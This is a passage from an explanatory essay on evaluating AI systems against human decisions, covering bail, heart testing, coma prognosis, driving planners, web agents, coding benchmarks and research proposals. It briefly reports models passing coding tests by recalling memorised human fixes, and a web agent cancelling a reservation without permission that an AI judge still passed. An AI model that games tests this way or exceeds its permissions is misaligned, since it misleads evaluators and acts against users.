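- **Some judge is lenient enough.** Contraction can only make the lenient judge stricter. It can't test an algorithm that would release 95 people, because no judge released that many.
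- **There are enough cases.** With 100 defendants per judge, a gap of three failures could easily be due to chance, so a real study needs far more.

The score also measures the lenient judge and the algorithm together, because the ten people the judge jailed stay in jail throughout. Suppose the algorithm alone would have jailed only six of those ten. To keep 20 people in jail, it would have to jail four more of the people the judge released. If one of those four had missed court, 10 known failures would remain, plus between zero and four among the people the judge jailed but the algorithm would have released. The algorithm's true total would be between 10 and 14, so at worst it would tie with the strict judge.

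### Bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made this kind of comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of about 758,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm used a defendant's age, current charges and criminal record to predict whether the person would miss court.

Some of the evidence did not depend on the missing outcomes. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%. More than half of those released then missed court, so whatever the judges had noticed about them did not make them safe to release.

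The researchers then simulated jailing people in the algorithm's order of risk. This policy could reduce failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures. To calculate these figures, the researchers used released defendants with similar files to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants whom the algorithm would release. Those estimates can be wrong if judges used private information to decide whom to jail. However, the algorithm also did better than the stricter judges when the researchers used contraction, which doesn't need those estimates.

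Another objection is that judges may care less about missed court dates than about other things, such as preventing violent crime or not jailing a parent who would lose a job. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these aims and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they looked at, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. But they could only check aims that the data measured, and a judge who values something else could still reasonably prefer the judges' decisions to the algorithm's.

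The simulations also assume that the algorithm's ranking decides who goes to jail, but judges can usually overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and often departed from it. The law there lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, which weakens the objection that judges may have other aims. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release more people wouldn't look less accurate.

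On average, overriding the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The better and worse judges used the information in the file similarly, so the difference seems to come from how they used information that wasn't in it. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the worse ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

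Private information is therefore a problem for evaluators, but it is a poor general defense of human decisions, because most judges in this city had more information than the algorithm and still did worse.

### Giving a range instead of a guess

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess the missing outcomes can calculate the best and worst cases, a method economists call *partial identification*. In the contraction example, 18 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants missed court and 10 were in jail. If none of those 10 would have missed court, the failure rate with all 100 released would be 18%. If all 10 would have, it would be 28%. The strict judge's figures give a range of 14% to 34%. Since the two groups of defendants are alike, both ranges apply, and the evaluator can use the narrower one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives such limits for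 any number of decision-makers and shows that the best lower limit comes from the most lenient one.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. If the evaluator assumes that jailed defendants would miss court between 20% and 60% of the time, the range shrinks to between 20% and 24%. An even stronger assumption is that the trend across judges continues. The lenient judge released 10 more people than the strict one and had 4 more failures, so releasing the last 10 might add another 4, for a total of 22%. Angelova and colleagues used a more careful version of this extrapolation. They got similar results when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants.

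A range too wide to be useful on its own can still settle a comparison between two rules, because their results can differ only through the people they treat differently. Liu and colleagues apply this to a test of accuracy and fairness, where fairness means making a given decision at similar rates for two groups. In some cases, the known outcomes show that the current rule isn't the best available. The researchers can then construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in US employment discrimination cases, where one legal question is whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative. Applications to real data are still under development.

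Ranges can also help separate mistakes from unusual aims. Suppose a judge jails one group of defendants and releases another, although even in the worst case the jailed group would miss court less often. A judge who cared equally about missed court dates in both groups would have no reason to do this, so the decisions suggest a mistake about risk. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) used a framework by the economist Ashesh Rambachan to examine whether New York City judges' decisions reflected mistakes or could instead reflect preferences and information missing from the data. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's own estimate that at least 20% of judges in the city make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Concluding that judges made mistakes still requires an assumption about their aims, because a judge who valued one group's freedom much more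 than the other's could make the same decisions without misjudging any risk.

### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Evaluators can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court, but they can check whether an untested patient later had a heart attack, which gives them a second way to learn what a test would have found. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used this method to study 246,874 emergency visits to a large academic hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm on some of the visits to predict whether a test would reveal a blocked artery in the heart, then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions about whom to test.

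When a doctor tested a patient the algorithm rated as low-risk, the result showed whether the doctor or the algorithm was right. The average test cost $86,683 per year of life gained, which US health economists usually consider acceptable. But tests cost $357,787 per year of life gained for the less risky half of tested patients and $62,733 for the riskier half. With a limit of $150,000 per year of life gained, doctors could have skipped 49% of the tests.

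When a doctor didn't test a patient the algorithm rated as high-risk, the researchers had no test result to check the rating against, and the doctor may have had a good reason not to test. For example, the algorithm's original data didn't include electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs to the model, its risk estimate fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients who had one. The doctors had apparently seen something reassuring that the original data didn't contain.

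To check whether doctors were right not to test some patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer followed untested patients for 30 days. In the highest-risk group, 9.16% had a serious heart problem or died, a rate at which medical guidelines say doctors should have tested them. The doctors may have recognized the danger but thought these patients were too frail for an invasive test. They would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, so the researchers excluded everyone who had one. The rate fell to 5.66%, which suggests that doctors did know some things the algorithm didn't, but it was still above the guideline threshold.

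The strongest evidence came from differences between shifts. A high-risk patient's chance of getting a test ranged from 4.3% to 24.6%, depending on which triage team was working. Like the random assignment of judges, this variation had little to do with the patients themselves. High-risk patients who arrived during high-testing shifts had 29.6% fewer heart attacks, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths over the following year. Across all patients, extra testing had no significant effect.

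An AI system scored against these doctors' decisions would lose points for recommending tests that seem to have saved lives. If it were scored only against test results, it would get no credit for those recommendations, because the untested patients had no results. The shift comparison has a limit similar to that of contraction. No shift came close to testing all high-risk patients, so the data can't show what would happen if one did.

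### When a prognosis helps to cause a death

In some cases, neither a later event nor a more lenient decision-maker can reveal the missing outcome. Many people whose hearts have stopped and been restarted remain in a coma. Doctors and families then decide whether to continue life support. If they stop it because recovery seems unlikely, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up.

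*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients at one American hospital. It treats the outcome as known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left the hospital. For the other 1,429 (57%), the outcome was unknowable. Life support was withdrawn in 867 of those cases, and in the other 562, organ failure or another cardiac arrest occurred before anyone could see whether the brain would recover.

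Counting all of these deaths as failures to recover is a common shortcut, but it can make a false prognosis look true. Suppose doctors believe that patients with a certain sign have almost no chance of waking up, when in fact 10% would if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw treatment from 95 out of 100 such patients, and all 95 die. There is a 59% chance that none of the other five wakes up (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If none does, the records show 100 patients and no recoveries. An AI system that predicts death for everyone with the sign gets a perfect score, and the doctors have no reason to change their minds. Critical care researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If hospitals started using the system, it could also influence the next set of records.

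The range of possible recovery rates can be very wide. About 1,250 of the patients in the study were in the deepest category of coma, with some loss of brainstem reflexes. About 63 of them are known to have recovered and about 236 are known not to have. The outcome is unknowable for the remaining 950. The recovery rate was 5% if none of those 950 could have recovered, and 81% if all of them could have. Ruling out the higher figure, which nobody believes, takes medical judgment as well as data.

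The study therefore used expert estimates that an earlier project had collected. Between three and five experts read a summary of each case with an unknowable outcome and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left the hospital if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Most of their answers were 1% or lower.

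Shen and colleagues then trained models with two goals, predicting the known outcomes and staying close to the experts on the unknowable ones:

total error = error on known cases + λ × (average squared distance from the experts)

When λ (lambda) is 0, the experts have no influence on the model, and higher values give them more. The researchers also varied how much weight the models gave to patients known to have done poorly. They measured the results in three ways. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the patients. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The third measure is the average distance between the models' predictions and the experts' estimates.

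| Model | Weight on poor outcomes | λ | AUC, known cases | Brier score, known cases | Distance from experts, unknowable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 1 | 0 | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate expert influence | 8 | 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong expert influence | 32 | 4 | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models are equally good by AUC but differ on other measures. For patients whose outcomes can't be known, the first model's estimates of the chance of recovery typically differ from the experts' by about 41 percentage points, mostly because the model is far more optimistic. The other two models are much closer to the experts but much worse at predicting what happened to the patients whose outcomes are known. Since 68% of those patients recovered, giving each of them a 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than either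 model's score.

The trade-off probably exists because the models had only a few facts about each patient, such as age, heart rhythm and early response to pain. Two patients can look alike on those measures even if a doctor at the bedside had good reason to keep treating one and stop treating the other. A model has to give both the same probability, which can't be right for both. More detailed data might ease the trade-off, and the researchers report that adding information about blood pressure drugs improved performance in early experiments.

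The experts' estimates may be too pessimistic, because doctors learn what to expect from patients whose treatment often stopped early. Experts who all learned from similar records could share this pessimism, so agreement with them isn't a good reason to choose the third model. The first model predicts known outcomes best, but that isn't a good reason to trust it either, since doctors probably kept treating those patients partly because they were more likely to recover. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups separately, and don't claim to know the true chances of recovery in the unknowable cases.

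### Filling gaps where experts agree

Collecting expert estimates for more than a thousand patients takes a lot of work. It is easier to infer what experts think from decisions they have already made. Contraction depends on judges disagreeing, because lenient judges' releases reveal outcomes for the kinds of defendants that strict judges detain. Consistency among experts can help with the cases where they agree.

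Suppose every loan officer at a bank denies applicants who have defaulted on three loans in the past year. The bank then has no repayment data for such people, even from its most lenient officer. Standard statistical corrections give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the denied ones, but this bank has none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that such corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the decision-makers knew. It proposes adding cases to the training data based on the experts' consistent decisions. In this example, the bank would treat the applicants whom every officer denies as if they had defaulted.

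This is sensible for people with three recent defaults. It also keeps an AI system from rating them as safe just because its data has no examples of them failing to repay the bank. But the method assumes that experts agree because they are right, and the bank can't check this against repayments it never observed. If a bank had applied the method to its denials from 1950, it would have recorded its officers' prejudice as data about how the applicants behaved. A bank could test the assumption by lending to a small random sample of the people it normally turns away and seeing who repays. It would lose money on some of the loans, but it would have outcomes that didn't depend on an officer's opinion. Doctors and judges can't run such an experiment as easily, because a bad decision can lead to someone's death.

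## Tasks with more than one good answer

A bank has to risk money to find out what would have happened if its officers had decided differently. A board game carries almost no such risk, because a program can try a move that no expert would choose and play the game to the end.

### Go and chess

In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go by having it play against itself, without any human games. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on recorded games between people. This second network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was much better at Go and beat it within its own first day of training. An evaluator who scored the two by how often they matched expert moves would have picked the weaker player.

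In some of AlphaGo Zero's mismatches, the expert's move was presumably worse, so the error was in the human record. But a flawless program can score below 100% even if the record contains no errors. Suppose that 40% of the positions in a set of games have two equally good best moves and the rest have one. The experts always play a best move, and when there are two, they choose each half the time. A flawless program matches them on all of the positions with one best move and on half of the others, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

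The chess program Maia, released in 2020, is designed to match human moves. Its developers trained separate versions on online games by players at different skill levels, and each version predicts what a player at that level would do, including blunders. Stronger chess engines predict those moves less well. Maia is therefore the better choice for a teacher who wants to know which traps a beginner will fall into, and it should be evaluated against the move the person played, even when that move loses the game.

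### How a crash can beat a safe lane change

Driving software is meant to drive well, but developers often score it as they would score Maia, by how closely it matches human choices. In *open-loop evaluation*, a planner (the part of the software that chooses where to go) proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the evaluator compares it with the path a human driver took from the same starting point. The car never follows the proposed path. A common score is the average distance in meters between the planned and recorded positions.

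Suppose a car is waiting at a red light in the right lane, and the human driver stops 2 meters behind it. Planner A moves into the empty left lane and stops level with where the human stopped. Planner B stays in the right lane but brakes late.

| Distance from the human's path | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A, safe lane change | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m | 2.4 m |
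| Planner B, late brake | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 3.0 m | 1.9 m |

Planner B scores better, even though its path ends 3 meters past the human's stopping point and 1 meter inside the other car.

*NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a large driving benchmark, gives a similar example. A driver can reasonably merge immediately or a little later, but a score based on distance from the recorded trajectory penalizes whichever option the recorded driver didn't choose.

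Distance scores can also favor a compromise that no driver would choose. Suppose half of all drivers pass a rock 2 meters to its left and half pass 2 meters to its right. A plan to pass 2 meters to the left is 0 meters from half of the drivers and 4 meters from the rest, for an average of 2. A plan to drive straight into the rock is 2 meters from every driver, so its average is also 2. If the score uses squared distances, as training often does, the plan that hits the rock averages 4 and the plan that passes on the left averages 8, so hitting the rock gets the better score.

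### Driving without looking

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested how much a planner needs to see to get a good distance score. They used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. They built a small network that had no cameras or other sensors for detecting its surroundings and received only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

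Its average distance from the human's path was 0.29 meters. The best camera-based planner in the comparison, which also knew the car's speed and motion, averaged 0.37 meters, and another well-known one averaged 1.03. The researchers derived the turn command from the same human path used for scoring. They set it to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than 2 meters to that side in the next three seconds, a common practice in the field. Without the command, the error was 0.35 meters, still slightly lower than the best camera-based planner's.

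The network did well because most of the recorded driving was nearly straight, so the car's recent motion was a good predictor of where it went next. Its collision rate was higher than the best camera-based planner's, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference was only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-meter squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although no one had hit anything. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" that couldn't drive a real car.

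The camera-based planners may also have made little use of their camera images. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that planners given the car's own speed and motion tended to rely mostly on that information. A developer who used the nuScenes distance score to choose between such planners would learn little about how well they respond to pedestrians.

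### Letting the planner drive

In *closed-loop evaluation*, the planner controls the car, usually in a simulator, and the evaluator scores what happens. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested planners in both open and closed loop on nuPlan, which draws on 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how close the planner's path is to the human's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers safety, progress, speed limits and comfort in a 15-second simulation. In the version below, other vehicles react to the car. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

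| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that predicts the human's path | 86 | 54 |
| Simple rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| The same rules, choosing the best of 15 simulated plans | 42 | 92 |
| The 15-plan version, with a network adjusting the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

The network that best predicted the human drove poorly, and the simple rules, now more than twenty years old, drove better than any learned planner in the study. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the benchmark, reports the same reversal with a different learned planner, which scored 0.52 to the rules' 0.30 in open-loop tests but 0.46 to their 0.76 in closed-loop tests.

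The planner in the fourth row shows how weakly the open-loop score was related to driving quality. The simulator's steering and speed control used only the first two seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues let a network adjust only the rest. The car drove just as well, but the planner's open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84.

One reason for the gap is that small errors build up. In one scenario, the path-predicting network starts in the lane the human chose. After half a second of simulation, the car is slightly off course. The network extrapolates from this error, and the car eventually leaves the road. The simple rules choose a different lane from the human's but keep the car on the road throughout. More generally, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test covers only situations the human driver got into, while a closed-loop test covers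 those that result from the planner's own driving.

The last row of the table doesn't show that the 15-plan version drives better than a person. The human's path is a replayed recording, so it can't respond when simulated traffic moves differently from the recorded traffic. When the other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements, the human's path scores 94 and the 15-plan version 93. The benchmark also favored the 15-plan version, because that version chose plans using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's, and it was built on the same car-following rules that the simulated traffic followed.

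### Better open-loop scores

Closed-loop tests are slow and need an elaborate simulator, so researchers have looked for open-loop scores that predict closed-loop results. One alternative, NAVSIM, scores a planned four-second path on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, instead of on its distance from the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores with results from a closed-loop simulator. For eight planners, the NAVSIM and closed-loop rankings had a correlation of 0.90. For seven planners scored by distance, the correlation was 0.36 in the expected direction and not statistically significant, though seven planners are too few to rule out a real link.

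The NAVSIM score still put some planners in the wrong order. One of the eight planners had the best safety scores and ranked third overall on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulator's penalties for driving too slowly. An extended version of NAVSIM still partly judges planners against the human driver, because it waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human broke it too.

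NAVSIM's checks depend on knowing where everything on the road is and where it is going, which is hard with a flock of birds. Waymo, the robotaxi company, therefore asked people to rate several possible paths. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult scenes, such as a construction zone or an animal on the road. For the scenes used in scoring, a model generated up to 64 possible paths, software narrowed these to about a dozen, and trained raters picked three that represented different choices. Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and could take off more for a combination of faults. At least one path in each scene had to be acceptable.

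A planner gets a path's full rating for staying close enough to it, and less for straying:

score = rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here r is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. The evaluator calculates this separately for the sideways and lengthwise distances and uses the larger result. At about 40 km/h and above, the sideways limit is 1 meter after three seconds and 1.8 meters after five, and the lengthwise limits are four times as large. If a path has a rating of 10 and the planner is 1.2 meters to its side after three seconds, r is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 6.3. If the planner is within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the two scores average 8.2. The evaluator compares the planner with all three rated paths and uses the best match.

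Two different choices can now both earn full marks, which changes the rankings. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, the rater-based score was only loosely related to distance from the driven path. One entry's distance error was among the smallest, but its rater score was much lower than most.

Three paths still don't cover every good choice. The lowest possible final score is 4, so a sensible maneuver that isn't among the three gets the same score as driving into a wall. The test is also open-loop, a limitation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the cost of realistic simulation. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of unusual scenes from southwestern Germany that, like Waymo's, allows for several maneuvers.

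### Booking a flight in a different order

AI agents that use websites have the same problem. Mind2Web, a dataset released in 2023, contains more than 2,000 tasks on real websites, each with the sequence of clicks and entries a person used to complete it. At each step of the standard test, an agent sees the page the person was on and has to choose the same button or field and take the same action on it. The agent succeeds at the task only if every step matches. This is an open-loop test, because the agent's choices never change what it sees next.

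On a travel site, one person may enter the date before the destination and another may do the reverse. If a task has two steps with two equally good choices each, a flawless agent that picks at random will fully match a recording of one person's actions only one time in four. The test can also be too easy, because the evaluator puts the agent back on the person's path after every wrong click, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes.

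Online-Mind2Web, released in 2025, instead has agents carry out 300 tasks on live websites. People or an AI judge then review what each agent did and decide whether it completed the task, so an agent gets credit for any route that works. But websites change, so an agent might fail a task in June that it would have passed in May. The judge can also make mistakes. In Im's study, a judge passed an airline agent for politely canceling a reservation it had no permission to cancel.

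### When a merged fix becomes the test

Programmers can solve a problem in many ways, and a computer can check a solution by running it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses both facts to test AI systems on problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem pairs a bug report or request with the change a person wrote to resolve it, which the project's maintainers merged. That change usually came with tests. The evaluator gives an AI system the report or request and the old code, but not the person's change or the tests. The system's solution passes if it satisfies the tests that failed on the old code and pass with the person's change, as well as the tests that passed both before and after that change, which check that nothing else broke.

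The system's code therefore doesn't have to look like the person's. But someone wrote the tests to check one particular change, and the tests can depend on its details. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* acknowledged that the tests were often too specific and introduced a version with 500 problems that software engineers had screened for such flaws.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the cleaner version still had the same flaws. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features the description hadn't mentioned, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

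One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The person who solved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. A working solution that gave the function a different name would crash the tests. In another task, the human's change fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The tests covered all three, but the description given to AI systems mentioned only one.

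The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard for its model. Nobody audited the other 362. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A programmer who solved everything correctly but failed those 82 for not guessing the hidden details would score about 84%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement.

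A system can pass a flawed test by remembering the human's solution rather than by programming well. The projects' code is public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the human fixes or details of the problem descriptions. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered nearly impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had added this parameter.

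OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests, but it also published evidence that its own model had been exposed to some of the answers.

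### Would a maintainer accept it?

A solution can pass every test and still be one that no project would want. The coding company Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a solution. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, which can include minor style points.

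An AI model can adapt the tests to an agent's choice of function names or wording, which would prevent the `get_annotation` failure. Each task's author also tries to write a valid solution that differs from the reference one. If that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid and need revision.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged. Reviewers often found that the merged code mishandled unusual cases, and an AI agent found a security hole in one merged change. The tasks thus came from the record of human work, but the merged code usually wasn't good enough to be the reference solution. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

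Criteria written by a maintainer can still favor one way of doing things. One task in the original version asked for a function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but the solution failed a blocker. The maintainer had a sound reason, because if someone later changed how the function prints warnings, the other lines would no longer match. Another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a correction later. Qualified people disagree about such things, and each FrontierCode score reflects the standards of the people who wrote the task. Tests and an AI grader, rather than a maintainer, apply the criteria to each new solution, so the score estimates whether the maintainer would accept the work.

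### Ninety thousand research proposals

A research idea can't be tested until someone does the research. One way to score an AI's ideas is to hide a published paper and see whether the AI can come up with the same idea. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026, *Reconstruction*) gave seven leading models only the list of earlier work that a paper cited and asked them to work out the paper's idea. The models succeeded on 3.4% to 15.0% of papers. But the same reading list could lead to many good projects, so an idea that doesn't match the paper's may still be good.

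*IdeaTaste*, a benchmark released in November 2026, reduces this problem by comparing AI proposals with everything a field published. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and computing, and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026, which ranged from 1,136 in the smallest area to 5,188 in the largest.

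For citations, the comparison measures the overlap with the closest match. If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 works and have 10 in common, they cite 50 different works, and the overlap is 10/50 = 20%. For ideas, a language model summarizes each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. An AI judge compares each paper with the five most similar proposals and decides which headings match. Rarer matches count for more. If a quarter of human papers match another human paper on a heading, that heading has a weight of −log₂(1/4) = 2, and if only one in sixteen does, the weight is 4.

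Researchers don't often duplicate each other, so a score of 100% isn't a realistic goal. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The papers scored 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas. On average, the AI proposals scored roughly 5% on citations and 2% on ideas, or about 26% and 18% of the human level.

The AI proposals matched human researchers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans. For example, one 2026 paper addressed the delay when a large AI model has to load parts of itself from slower memory by retraining the model to favor parts it had used recently. One AI proposal suggested the same approach, while another suggested leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts to load in advance. That could also be a good solution, but it doesn't count as a match on approach.

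Human researchers had two advantages in this comparison. First, the larger areas had thousands of human papers to match, while most groups of AI proposals had only 300. When the team enlarged some of the AI groups to the size of the human set, their scores rose only slightly. Second, someone writing in July 2026 could read and respond to papers from March, as could everyone else in the field, while the agents' library stopped at the previous December. This advantage is harder to remove. Four of the six models may have seen some 2026 papers in training, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models. None of the six was among the strongest models available when the benchmark came out, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

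How often a model matched human ideas was also a poor guide to how good its own ideas were. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas and got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

### Overlooked opportunities or weaker ideas?

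The expert reviews were meant to test whether proposals that don't resemble published papers are good directions that researchers have overlooked or weaker ideas. Experts should rate them about as highly as matched proposals in the first case and lower in the second. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of the documents in each group had a match in the other group. Each document got two reviews, with scores from 0 to 100.

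| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a match | 39.2 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Human papers with a match | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers' expected-success scores support this, averaging 7.6 points lower for unmatched proposals than for matched ones. But the overall ratings differ by only 1.3 points, and each figure for AI proposals is based on just 48 documents. The averages also don't rule out a few excellent ideas among many poor ones. One reviewer gave an unmatched AI proposal an overall score of 75 and mistook it for a human paper.

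Reviewers could often tell the AI proposals from the human papers, labeling 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-written. If they marked down work they thought was AI-written, this would explain some of the gap between proposals and papers. It probably doesn't explain the gap between matched and unmatched proposals, because reviewers labeled both as AI-written equally often. The papers also had an advantage on expected success, since researchers tend to publish ideas that worked and drop the others.

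Shared habits among experts are a more serious problem for the test. The reviewers had experience reviewing research, and presumably learned what a promising approach looks like from much the same literature as the researchers who wrote the 2026 papers. If a whole field undervalues an approach, its researchers will publish few papers on it, and its reviewers will expect proposals that use it to fail. Such a proposal would have no match and a low score for expected success, just like a bad idea. The human papers without a match don't help to distinguish undervalued ideas from bad ones, because they were unmatched only in that no AI proposal resembled them, and a human reviewer may have found them entirely conventional.

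Experts have shared blind spots. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. A panel of the same professionals would probably have rated the move poorly if they had judged it beforehand without knowing who proposed it.

The unmatched proposals aren't necessarily good. Most unusual moves in Go are bad, and the reviewers may well be right about most of the proposals. Expert ratings can also be too generous to AI. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-written ideas initially rated higher than human ones, but the gap shrank once people carried out the projects. A better test would be to carry out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals and compare the results, instead of asking reviewers to predict them.

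## Human performance as the bar to reach

When an evaluation measures an AI system against human performance, rather than treating human answers as correct, the result depends on the human baseline, which varies with whom the evaluator tested and under what conditions. Reports that an AI is "better than humans" often omit these details.

### Eight people and one AI

Suppose the bank picks 100 old loans, 50 repaid and 50 not, and hides the outcomes. An AI system predicts which borrowers repaid and gets 75 right. The bank gives the same files to eight people, who earn a flat fee and have two minutes per file. Four members of the public score 52, 55, 58 and 61, and four loan officers score 66, 70, 72 and 84. The table shows what the bank could report, including what it might have found if it had changed one condition of the officers' test.

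| Human baseline | Score | Is the AI, at 75, better? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight people | 65 | Yes |
| Average of the four officers | 73 | Yes, narrowly |
| Officers' average, with a bonus for correct answers | 76 | No |
| Officers' average, if told that half the loans went bad | 77 | No |
| Officers' average, with ten minutes per file | 78 | No |
| Officers' average, with their usual spreadsheet | 79 | No |
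| Majority vote of the three weaker officers | 78 | No |
| Best officer | 84 | No |

The majority vote relies on the three officers making independent mistakes. The instruction about bad loans matters because few loans go bad in ordinary work, so an officer who doesn't know the real share of bad loans will predict repayment too often.

With 100 files, chance could easily move the AI's score by 8 points either way, so its two-point lead over the officers is weak evidence that it is better. The best officer's 84 is probably partly luck, since someone would score highest even if all the officers were equally skilled.

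The bank should choose the row that fits its decision. If it wants to replace its officers, it should test them with their normal time and tools. If it wants to know whether the AI can do something no officer can, it should compare the AI with the best officer or a team.

### What studies report about the people they test

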